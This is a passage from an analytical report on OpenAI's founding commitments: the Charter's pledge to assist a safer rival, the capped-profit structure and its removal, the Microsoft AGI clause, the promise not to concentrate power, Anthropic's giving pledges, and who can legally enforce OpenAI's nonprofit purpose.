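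Some journalists assumed that the post replaced the 2018 document. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) treated it as an update and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That conclusion goes too far, because the 2018 document is still in force and leaving the pledge out of the post does not cancel it. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) more cautiously observed that the emphasis had moved from the long-term risks of AGI towards power, prosperity and present-day problems.

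OpenAI is still interested in AGI, despite what the word count might suggest. *Built for broad benefit*, a later OpenAI statement, includes the goal to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* attributes the statement to Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The Charter treated AGI as something whose arrival OpenAI had to manage on humanity's behalf, whereas a personal AGI sounds more like a product.

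### Anthropic's wording

Anthropic has changed its stated purpose less, from the "improvement of humanity" in its 2021 certificate to humanity's long-term benefit. Neither phrase contains the word "safe", so the word's absence from a mission statement is a poor measure of how OpenAI differs from its main rival. Willison, who looked at both companies' documents, found Anthropic's "much less interesting". Anthropic made its change in the certificate, which has more legal force than a tax return. But it had investors from early on, and its stated purpose never included a promise of freedom from financial pressure that could be deleted.

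### Verdict

Every version of OpenAI's mission has included a commitment to benefit humanity, but OpenAI has reinterpreted that commitment. Readers in 2015 would have understood it as the purpose of a donor-funded laboratory that shared its research. By March 2025, OpenAI was telling the US government that its mission was to ensure AI "benefits everyone" and that it was building AI to help people solve hard problems. Not For Private Gain pointed out that this could be read as a mission to make useful tools, which would hardly distinguish OpenAI from an ordinary technology company.

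OpenAI deserves more criticism for quietly dropping its claim to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." It was open about setting up a business and raising money, but it kept the claim in its tax returns for years after the claim stopped being accurate, and its published explanation of the new mission sentence did not mention the removal.

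## What did OpenAI's pledge to assist a safer competitor require, and was it ever triggered?

In the "Long-term safety" section of its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a rival under certain conditions. The rival must be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and the promise takes effect if it "comes close to building AGI before we do". OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", and it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a condition that might trigger the promise.

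The pledge to assist a safer competitor would require a larger sacrifice from OpenAI than any other promise in its Charter, because keeping it in full might mean giving up its main business.

### What each term leaves open

The Charter does not appoint anyone to judge whether a rival meets the conditions, so most of the decisions fall to OpenAI.

| Words in the clause | What they leave open | Who decides |
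|---|---|---|
| "value-aligned" | Whose values count, and what would prove that a project shares them | OpenAI |
| "safety-conscious" | Whether sincere concern is enough, or the project also needs a good safety record | OpenAI, with limited knowledge of a rival's work |
| "comes close" | How near is near, for a technology that nobody has built | OpenAI |
| "before we do" | Whether a small lead is enough | OpenAI, since outsiders cannot see its unreleased models |
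| "stop competing" | Whether OpenAI must withdraw products or only end its own attempt to build AGI | OpenAI |
| "start assisting" | Whether to offer staff, money, computing power or safety research | OpenAI and the rival |
| "case-by-case agreements" | Every practical term, including who controls the result | OpenAI and the rival, subject to the law |
| "a better-than-even chance" | Whose forecast to use | OpenAI |

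"Before we do" could mean that the rival gets close to AGI earlier than OpenAI does, or that the rival is likely to finish first. A rival with a lead of a few weeks would qualify on the first reading but perhaps not on the second. The numerical example doesn't settle which is meant, because it mentions only the rival's chance of success and not OpenAI's. If four labs are equally close to AGI and each has a 60% chance of building it within two years, every rival meets the condition, although none has more than a 25% chance of being first.

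OpenAI also gave this condition only as an example. It wrote that a "typical" condition "might be" this one, so a director could accept that a rival had met it and still argue that the case was not typical.

Stopping is a firmer obligation than assisting because OpenAI can end its own attempt to build AGI without anyone's consent. Assistance requires an agreement that the rival could refuse, perhaps because it did not want a competitor's staff near its models. But the Charter predates ChatGPT and does not indicate whether "stop competing" would cover a consumer product with paying customers.

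The clause also fits awkwardly with the Charter's next section, "Technical leadership", where OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". OpenAI can follow both only in sequence, by staying ahead for as long as it can and giving way once a suitable rival gets close. It would then have to decide for itself that it had lost, after spending years trying to win.

### Amodei's demand and Microsoft's reported veto

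Dario Amodei pressed for the clause while he was still at OpenAI, according to notes of his that The New Yorker described in its 2026 investigation of Altman. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, which summarized the investigation, Amodei wanted a "merge and assist" clause under which OpenAI would donate its resources to a rival that came closer to building AGI safely. The published Charter is vaguer and mentions neither a merger nor a donation.

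When OpenAI negotiated its first large investment from Microsoft in 2019, Amodei's top safety demand was to preserve the clause. Tech Brew reports that as the deal closed, he learned Microsoft had received the power to veto any such merger.

If that is right, OpenAI left the promise on its website after giving Microsoft the power to block a merger, the fullest way of honoring it. OpenAI could still have partly honored the clause by stopping training of new models, lending staff or handing over its safety research. But readers of the Charter would have had no way of knowing that a merger now needed approval from Microsoft, which had a commercial interest in OpenAI's success.

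The account is limited evidence because Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors and the 2019 contract is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the veto worked or whether it survived later changes to the partnership. Still, the allegation is specific enough that the contract could disprove it.

When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, it wrote into the operating agreement that the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Not For Private Gain quoted the passage in a letter to the attorneys general in May 2025. The assist clause therefore had contractual backing for several years, and an investor could not easily have complained that helping a rival would reduce profits. The reported veto could have been in force at the same time, because ranking the Charter above profit does not determine who has to approve a merger.

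### Had a rival triggered the clause by 2026?

In March 2026, critics argued that the pledge had already been triggered. Altman had been predicting shorter timelines to AGI, and rivals' models ranked above OpenAI's on a public leaderboard. The critics reasoned that if AGI was probably about two years away and a rival was ahead, OpenAI's own rule required it to stop competing and start helping. Their argument also assumes that the leading rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious.

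The forecasts are the strongest part of the case that the condition has been met, because a company whose chief executive says AGI is near will find it hard to deny that somebody is close to building it. But the forecasts don't identify who will build it. If Altman expects OpenAI to get there first, his short timeline is a reason to think the condition has not been met.

The ranking is weaker evidence. Public rankings compare released models on particular tasks or user preferences, but the Charter's pledge depends on how close a project is to building systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The rankings may not include the labs' best models. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports an interview in which Altman said that the most advanced models were still unreleased and needed more safety work before capabilities advanced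 much further. First place also changes when a lab releases a new model, and it would not make sense to wind up a company each time.

A competitor with a clear lead would still have to qualify on values and safety. Anthropic, which built its identity around safety, is the obvious candidate, but there is no agreement that it meets the standard. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives", Oreskovic reports.

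At a New York Times conference on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Altman was asked about Anthropic's safety practices and answered, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) quotes him as adding that "the race dynamic in the fog of war" was a bad thing. Altman had an obvious reason not to praise a competitor that week, and he did not say that Anthropic was unsafe. Still, his answer exposes a practical problem with the clause. OpenAI has to decide whether a rival is safety-conscious, but its chief executive says he lacks the information to do so.

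Labs could reduce that ignorance by inspecting each other's work. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal to do this, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Mutual testing would not oblige either company to stop competing, but it would give OpenAI a better basis than reputation for judging a competitor.

The clause is also written for a race with one leader. If several labs are level, OpenAI has no obvious project to join, and helping one of them could make the others hurry. The clause therefore helps least in a close contest among several companies, which is the kind of race OpenAI was worried about and wrote it to prevent.

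The last of the usual replies is antitrust law, which in the US restricts mergers that would substantially reduce competition and agreements between competitors not to compete. In a post that Oreskovic quotes, Amodei wrote about slowing AI development and said that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". A merger of two leading labs would face at least as much legal difficulty.

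This antitrust argument concerns what OpenAI could lawfully do after a rival qualified, so it does not help settle whether one has. Antitrust law also does not force a company to stay in a market, so OpenAI could decide on its own to stop building AGI and then ask regulators what help it could give. OpenAI also knew in 2018 that its "case-by-case agreements" would be with competitors.

The March argument fails, mainly because a public ranking cannot establish that a rival is closer to AGI and because nobody has shown that this rival qualifies under the clause. It is more persuasive as a criticism of the clause itself, because OpenAI can reject any such argument by disputing one of several undefined terms, and no outside body is responsible for settling the dispute.

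### Is the clause legally binding?

According to the written summary of 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *OpenAI*, recorded a week after the October 2025 restructuring, the clause "remains binding". Readers could easily take this as the legal opinion of the guest, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan.

Whitmer's own statements were more careful. He told the host, Rob Wiblin, that he would have liked OpenAI to put some of the Charter into the certificate of incorporation of its public benefit corporation, but that it had not. He also co-wrote Not For Private Gain's November 2025 assessment, which says OpenAI "re-committed" to the clause but adds that the commitment would have to be in the certificate to legally bind the corporation.

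The 2025 memorandum between the California Attorney General and OpenAI has one sentence on the Charter. It says that the corporation "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". This directly requires only publication. The part about using the principles is a description, although a lawyer for the state could argue that the attorney general relied on it as a representation. The Delaware Department of Justice's wording is firmer, but it still falls short of an order to stop competing. The Charter's principles also include staying at the cutting edge, and directors would have to weigh that against the pledge to assist a competitor.

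Several other features of the memorandum leave the clause exposed:

- The list of events that require 21 days' notice to the attorney general does not include a change to the Charter. Nor is the Charter among the documents that the corporation needs the nonprofit's approval to amend.
- The memorandum refers to the Charter "as published" at an address on OpenAI's website. This could mean the text as it stood in October 2025 or whatever text OpenAI keeps there.
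- The parties agreed that the memorandum contains all of their terms. A critic therefore cannot rely on an unwritten understanding that OpenAI would stand aside for a rival.

OpenAI would have to notify the attorney general in advance if it agreed to merge into a safer competitor and the merger changed who controlled the corporation. But nothing in the memorandum would require it to tell anyone if it recognised that a competitor qualified and carried on regardless.

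The best legal argument for the clause relies on the memorandum's rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. OpenAI placed the assist clause under the heading of safety and justified it by the need for time to take precautions. An attorney general could therefore argue that deciding to keep racing against a safer project is a safety issue, and that the directors may not consider the profits OpenAI would lose by stopping. The directors could answer that humanity is better off with OpenAI in the race. A court might well accept that answer, but only if the directors had considered the question honestly.

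Regulators seem to care about the Charter. An attorney in the Delaware attorney general's office called it "one of the key concessions that we got" in a Financial Times interview that Not For Private Gain quotes. Whitmer expects the Charter to guide the attorneys general in their oversight even if it does not guide the company. That gives the clause some practical force, because OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter.

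The restructuring therefore changed the clause's legal position. It ended the arrangement in which the for-profit's operating agreement ranked the Charter above profit in every kind of decision. It also gave state officials, for the first time, a written commitment about the Charter that they could cite against OpenAI.

The clause's absence from OpenAI's April 2026 principles did not change any of this, but it affects how much we should expect OpenAI's leaders to act on the clause. Earlier that month, Altman wrote on his personal blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". Desmarais reports that his remedy was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring".

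Following the assist clause would concentrate power, because the leading project would gain more of the field's talent and computing power and have one less competitor. The conflict was already present in the Charter, which also commits OpenAI to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Altman therefore has a principled reason to distrust the clause, although distrusting it also suits his company's interests.

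### What OpenAI's leaders now say about joining forces

In 2026 Altman often spoke about cooperation between labs, but he meant arrangements that would apply to all of them. When Fortune asked in September why he did not meet the heads of the other leading labs to agree on a safety plan, he replied, "I think that will happen." The exchange was part of a wider debate about slowing the growth of AI capabilities.

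He was more specific with his own staff in October. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that he had told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. A Chinese account of the report by 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, gives the details, which came from two people who knew what he had said:

- **An international regulator.** A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would enforce safety standards on AI developers. Altman favored this option, and he had proposed something similar with Brockman and Sutskever in May 2023.
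- **A merger of the labs.** Altman called this the "Demis" plan, after Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who had suggested it about ten years earlier. The leading companies would in effect combine, or pool their results, in an institution modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, which would supply new models to the countries taking part.
- **One dominant company.** Altman named this one after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The first developer whose AI could improve itself would use its economic power to deprive everyone else of computing capacity, or, in the phrase from The Information's headline, it "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI models run. Altman considered this plainly bad and said he included it for completeness.

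None of these options is the assist clause. The merger comes closest, but it would have all the leading labs give up their independence together, whereas the clause would have only OpenAI do so. Some employees took the third option as a veiled criticism of Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to some of its senior people. If Altman does think Anthropic might try to dominate the field, he is unlikely to judge it "value-aligned".

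Altman also told staff that the first two options would require companies or governments to coordinate on a large scale, and that OpenAI could not give ground to its competitors in the meantime. This remark is the most relevant to the assist clause, which requires OpenAI to give ground without waiting for anyone else. It did not contradict the Charter, because he was speaking of the present and no rival had qualified. The remark also reached the public at third hand. But if Altman had thought the clause might be triggered, he would have had good reason to mention it in a talk about how the race might end, and the published accounts do not report that he did.

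OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning a joint standards authority, which 龙 reports they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They still disagreed about whether it should test models itself or leave testing to outside organizations. Such a body could eventually provide the independent judgement of rivals' safety that the Charter lacks.

On November 30, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that, from a commercial perspective, competition "gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". They also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes these as limits for labs to agree on, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

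The Charter treats competition late in AI development as a danger that OpenAI should be ready to reduce by withdrawing. Altman and Brockman now present competition as partly protective, and want common rules to contain its risks. Such rules would still work if several labs were equally advanced, and would not require OpenAI to pick a winner. But rivals would have to agree to them, whereas OpenAI could keep its promise to stop competing without anyone else's consent.

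### Verdict: untested

The assist clause had not been tested by December 2026, because no rival had clearly met its conditions. OpenAI therefore did not break its promise by continuing to compete. It had not withdrawn the clause, which was still in the Charter.

OpenAI deserves little credit for this. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose how it would put the clause into practice. Neither the Charter nor the 2026 principles contains a procedure. The directors could decide that a competitor qualified, or never consider the question, and the public would not be able to tell which had happened.

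If a rival qualified, OpenAI would probably not keep the promise as readers in 2018 understood it. Its chief executive has told staff that the company cannot give ground, its leaders describe competition as a safeguard, and they could use the pledge's wording in several ways to say that its conditions have not been met. A state attorney general could put pressure on OpenAI over that choice but would struggle to reverse it.

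## What became of the promises to share AI's benefits and prevent concentrated power?

The assist clause covers what OpenAI would do if it were losing the race to AGI. OpenAI also made promises about what would happen if it won. It capped investors' profits, denied Microsoft any rights to AGI, and pledged in its Charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". By April 2026 it had abandoned the profit cap and the restriction on Microsoft.

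### How the capped profit worked

OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars, mainly for computing power. In the announcement, *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) called the new entity a "capped-profit" company. The arrangement worked like this:

1. Each investor negotiated a cap, which was the most they could ever receive, expressed as a multiple of what they put in.
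2. First-round investors had a cap of 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion.
3. Any return above an investor's cap went to the nonprofit. Employees' returns had caps too.

A 100-fold return is extraordinary, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI succeeded on a huge scale, which it thought possible. It expected success to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff, and it wanted most of that value to benefit everyone. In a 2020 remark quoted in the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), Altman worried that a successful AGI company might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", which he said was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

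OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower multiples, and at first they seem to have done so. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". Microsoft's terms fit that description. The company did not join the 100-fold round (Fortune, 2019), and in planning documents from early 2023 it targeted a return of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, roughly seven times its money. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported the figures when they came out at the Musk trial.

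In May 2023 Altman told Congress that "binding legal commitments" capped profits and that the nonprofit kept "all residual value for the benefit of humanity". But the parties to a private contract can agree to change it. The forum post cites reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged. If the increases compounded, a cap would double in less than four years and grow about sixfold in ten, so it would restrain investors only if the profits came early.

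### What the Foundation received instead

OpenAI abolished the caps on October 28, 2025, as part of the restructuring it had negotiated with the two attorneys general. On its structure page, OpenAI says that all shareholders now own the same "traditional stock", which rises in value with the company, without limit. Investors had pushed for the caps' removal. *Not for Private Gain* cited reports that some recent investments were conditional on it, and warned of a "massive reallocation of wealth from humanity at large" to shareholders.

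The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The further the price exceeds that level, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI's page does not give the formula.

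OpenAI's best argument for the exchange is that it gives the nonprofit money sooner. Taylor (2025), writing as chair of the board in *Built to benefit everyone*, said the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the caps, it would have received the excess profits only after investors had reached their limits, which might have taken decades or never happened. If AI creates dangers before it creates enormous profits, early money is worth more to a charity that wants to prepare for those dangers.

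The Foundation's holdings have grown since then. At the end of 2025, they consisted of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). By June 2026, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). A 26% stake would be worth about $222 billion at that valuation, but the Foundation's percentage has probably fallen because OpenAI announced new funding in February, and issuing new shares normally dilutes existing holders.

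The Foundation has given away very little of this so far. Its grants for 2025 came to about $41 million. Nearly all of that went to 208 community organizations in a December round of $40.5 million, described in the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Don Howard, head of the James Irvine Foundation, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that this was "an embarrassingly small amount of money". The OpenAI Foundation had held its new stake for only about two months by then, and the stake was in shares, not cash.

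The OpenAI Foundation's giving sped up in 2026. In March, Taylor promised in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it would invest at least $1 billion within a year in medical research, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. By early December, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026). It was therefore on course to keep that promise. Taylor's 2025 announcement set no deadline for a larger commitment of $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience, which remains untested.

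A billion dollars is only about 0.6% of the Foundation's holdings. Private foundations in the US generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion for the Foundation. But Altman described the nonprofit to Congress as a public charity, and the rule does not cover public charities, so the board largely decides how fast to give.

### Who gave up what: a hypothetical

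Suppose investors and employees can receive at most $1 trillion in total, and the nonprofit gets everything OpenAI distributes above that. In the alternative, the nonprofit holds a 26% stake and there are no caps. If OpenAI distributes *D* trillion dollars over its lifetime, the nonprofit receives *D* − 1 trillion under the caps (or nothing, if *D* is below 1) and 0.26 × *D* trillion with the stake. The two amounts are equal when *D* is 1 ÷ 0.74, or about $1.35 trillion.

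| Hypothetical total distributions | Nonprofit, with caps | Nonprofit, with 26% stake | Investors and staff, with caps | Investors and staff, with no caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $0.37 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.48 trillion |
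| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $1 trillion | $7.4 trillion |

If OpenAI is worth less than $1.35 trillion, the nonprofit gets more from its stake than it would have under the profit caps, and investors get less. Above that value, investors gain at the nonprofit's expense, and at $10 trillion they gain $6.4 trillion. In effect, the nonprofit gave up most of the money it would have received if OpenAI became the most valuable company in history, in exchange for a guaranteed share of any smaller success. OpenAI wrote the caps for enormous success because it thought it would be wrong for investors to keep everything in that case.

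The warrant would narrow the gap, but closing it at $10 trillion would require raising the Foundation's share from 26% to 90%. The $1 trillion figure may also make the restructuring look better than it was. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes reporting that the earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive about $100 billion in total. If nobody else had held a claim, the 26% stake would have been the better deal only below about $135 billion. Later investors and employees also had claims, so the true break-even point was probably higher.

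How bad the exchange was for the nonprofit depends on how likely the enormous outcome is. If the only possible outcomes were $1 trillion and $10 trillion, the caps would pay the nonprofit more on average than the exchange if the larger one had more than about a 4% chance. OpenAI's leaders, who were saying in 2025 that they knew how to build AGI, could hardly have called it less likely than that. They could still answer that competition among several labs would push prices down, so AGI might not make any one company so rich. Much of the benefit would then reach the public as cheap AI, leaving little excess profit to collect.

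OpenAI dropped its profit cap openly. Taylor did not mention caps in his announcement, but the company published the new terms, and anyone who knew the old structure could see that the limits were gone. OpenAI has reinterpreted its broader goal of sharing most of the value it creates. In 2019 it planned to do that mainly through the nonprofit's claim on returns above the cap. It now relies on the nonprofit's minority stake and on the usefulness of its products.

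### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". The AGI clause in their agreements excluded AGI from Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had "attained AGI", according to OpenAI's former structure page, which CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes. Altman told Congress in 2023 that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

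The clause was meant to serve the public by keeping the most powerful technology away from a company that answers to its shareholders. It also benefited OpenAI, whose board could have declared AGI to free the company from its obligations to Microsoft, its largest investor. Fortune (2025) noted that Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration. Microsoft used later negotiations to reduce that risk.

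| Agreement | Who would decide | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | All rights to the AGI system |
| 2023 addition, "Sufficient AGI" | OpenAI's board, using a method that Microsoft had approved | Its exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with an independent expert panel to verify the claim | Its exclusivity, its share of revenue and its rights to research methods, but not its license for models and products |
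| April 2026 | No decision needed | Nothing |

The 2023 addition used a financial test. According to The Decoder, OpenAI would reach "Sufficient AGI" when its board found that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to, whether or not it had earned them. This has little to do with the Charter's definition of AGI. A narrow but very profitable product might pass the test, and a highly capable system might fail it if strong competition kept profits low. The Decoder also reports that Microsoft's maximum was $92 billion in 2023 and has risen since, which fits the reports of rising caps.

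An expert panel would have been a better judge of whether AGI had been reached than either company, but by the time the companies agreed to one, its decision would affect much less. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and would now include "models post-AGI, with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI on its own, which its contract had reportedly barred until 2030.

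In a joint statement with Microsoft on February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for recognizing it had not changed. Two months later, *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, by OpenAI (2026), set out new terms without mentioning AGI. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but other companies can now have one too. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total that GeekWire, citing The Information, gives as $38 billion, and the payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge came to the same conclusion.

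OpenAI was open about dropping part of the AGI clause in October 2025, when it announced that Microsoft's rights would continue after AGI. It was much less open about ending what remained of the clause in April 2026. If OpenAI builds AGI before 2033, Microsoft will be able to use and sell it, which the 2019 agreement was supposed to prevent. But the 2026 terms also ended Microsoft's exclusive access and let OpenAI sell through any cloud provider, so Microsoft has rights to the technology for longer but less control over who else can use it.

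### The promise not to concentrate power

The Charter's pledge is broader than either of these financial arrangements. OpenAI commits to use any influence it has over AGI's deployment to benefit everyone, and not to enable uses that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The pledge covers AI as well as AGI, so it has applied since 2018.

OpenAI did not define "unduly" in its pledge about concentrating power, and the word allows for some concentration. On any reasonable reading, OpenAI would break the pledge by knowingly helping an official stay in power after losing an election, or by giving one company or government sole use of an AGI system. Selling a popular product to many customers would not break it, even if OpenAI became very rich. Less clear cases depend on facts that outsiders rarely have. For instance, the October 2025 agreement allowed OpenAI to offer its models to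 US national security agencies through any cloud provider. Whether that concentrates power depends on what the agencies do with the models.

Critics point mainly to Microsoft. Its agreements gave it an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology and three sources of income from the company. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers argued while questioning Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that Microsoft had gained more and more access to OpenAI. Nadella replied that Microsoft had negotiated the best deal it could and had taken a large risk, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). *Not for Private Gain* added that, under the restructuring OpenAI first proposed, AGI would presumably belong to the for-profit company and its investors. OpenAI later agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, which answers part of that complaint, but the investors still own most of the company.

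OpenAI argues in its defense that it spreads AI widely. In June 2026, on the day the company announced that it had confidentially filed to go public, Altman published a post arguing that AI should be broadly distributed instead of controlled by a handful of companies or governments (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). The company can also cite its nonprofit's power to appoint and replace directors, and the end of Microsoft's exclusive license.

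Much of this disagreement comes from treating access and control as the same thing. Wide access gives ordinary people abilities that only large organizations used to have, and that is a real check on concentrated power. But a company with a billion users still decides what its models will refuse to do, how much they cost and who may not use them. If AGI became as powerful as OpenAI expects, those decisions would matter more than how many people have an account.

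The pledge is untested in the situation it was mainly written for, since nobody has clearly used OpenAI's technology to gain undue power. The exclusive license to Microsoft is the closest OpenAI has come to a breach so far. But the license excluded AGI for most of its term, and Microsoft had competitors with strong models. It is a better example of OpenAI accepting a risk of concentrated power to raise money than of breaking the pledge.

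### Anthropic's giving pledges and the windfall clause

Anthropic left its investors' returns uncapped, but according to Ortutay, the company has promised to put at least 5% of its stock into a fund for public benefit, and its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

Anthropic itself made the stock pledge and has to carry it out. The seven founders made the 80% pledge personally, so Anthropic would not be breaking a promise if one of them changed their mind. In the US, a charity generally can't enforce a promise of a future gift unless it gave something in return or, in some states, relied on the promise, but a donor normally can't take back a completed gift. Both pledges are therefore much easier to revoke before the shares change hands than afterwards, unless Anthropic or the founders have signed binding agreements. In mid-November 2026, days before Anthropic's shares began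 trading, Ortutay described both as commitments and mentioned no completed transfer.

The effect of giving away "80% of their wealth" could depend heavily on when the founders measure that wealth, whether they give it away within a few years or leave it in their wills, and whether it goes to independent charities or ones they run. Giving it away may not reduce their control of the company, because voting power can be separate from ownership.

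The sums could still be very large. In the $10 trillion example above, a flat 5% would be worth $500 billion. If the founders together owned 10% of the company, an illustrative figure, 80% of their holdings would add $800 billion. The $1.3 trillion total would be half of what OpenAI's Foundation would get from a 26% stake, and about a seventh of what the capped structure would have given the nonprofit. Both of Anthropic's pledges are untested, and the first real evidence will be a record that the company or its founders have given up shares.

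In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a more ambitious idea, the "windfall clause". An AI company that adopted it would bind itself in advance to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous, measured as a share of world economic output. The company would owe little or nothing until then. OpenAI's caps had a similar purpose, but they depended on how much each investor had put in, not on the company's size relative to the world economy.

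No leading lab is known to have adopted the windfall clause, so there is no promise to judge. Part of the clause's appeal was that signing it would cost a company almost nothing while windfall profits seemed remote. That argument is harder to make to shareholders who have bought into companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, partly in the hope of those profits.

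## Who can enforce OpenAI's founding purpose?

OpenAI's profit caps were terms in private contracts, so the public could not sue when OpenAI removed them. The nonprofit's charitable purpose has stronger protection because the attorneys general of California and Delaware can take its directors to court over it. Elon Musk also tried to enforce that purpose in court, as a donor.

### Why a charity's assets stay tied to its purpose

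A charitable purpose is the public benefit that a nonprofit exists to provide, as stated in its certificate of incorporation. Everything the nonprofit owns must serve that purpose. If a charity raises money for a children's hospital, its directors cannot spend that money on a golf club, even if they all agree. The law holds directors to the stated purpose because donors have permanently given up their money and taxpayers have subsidized the charity through its tax exemption.

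A charitable trust is narrower because it can arise from a single gift. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, it requires property, a charitable purpose, and a giver who intends to create a trust. An attorney general can rely on the purpose in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, but Musk had to show that his gifts came with a specific purpose.

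State attorneys general sue charities on the public's behalf because most charities benefit too many people to give each one a right to sue. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, and a charity that had to answer a lawsuit from anyone who disliked its decisions would have to spend its money on legal defense.

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's Supreme Court let a minority of a college's trustees sue the rest of its board, partly because leaving all enforcement to one official was impractical. In 2005 a California court let a donor sue because UCLA had not hired anyone qualified for a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the donor had endowed. Both exceptions cover only people with a special interest in the charity.

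ProMarket (2024) asked who has the reasons, the economic incentives and the power to enforce a promise of safe AGI. The attorneys general have the power, but they have many other duties, and the public generally cannot force them to sue. Musk had plenty of incentive because he owned a competitor, but his right to sue was disputed from the start.

### How OpenAI came to keep its nonprofit in control

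OpenAI's leaders considered ending the nonprofit's control long before they announced a plan to do it. According to the court's order, Altman shared restructuring ideas with Microsoft in February 2022, and one aim was to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news of a planned conversion.

OpenAI published its proposal on December 27, 2024. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC but have no more say over it than any other minority shareholder.

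Former employees, legal scholars and nonprofit groups opposed the plan in an April 2025 open letter titled *Not for Private Gain*. The letter argued that no amount of money would serve the charitable purpose better than control of a leading AI company. It also warned the attorneys general that they would lose their power over OpenAI's technology. Attorneys general can supervise a nonprofit's directors, but those directors would no longer control the business. Only shareholders could then sue the company's board for neglecting the public benefit, and shareholders would usually want more profit.

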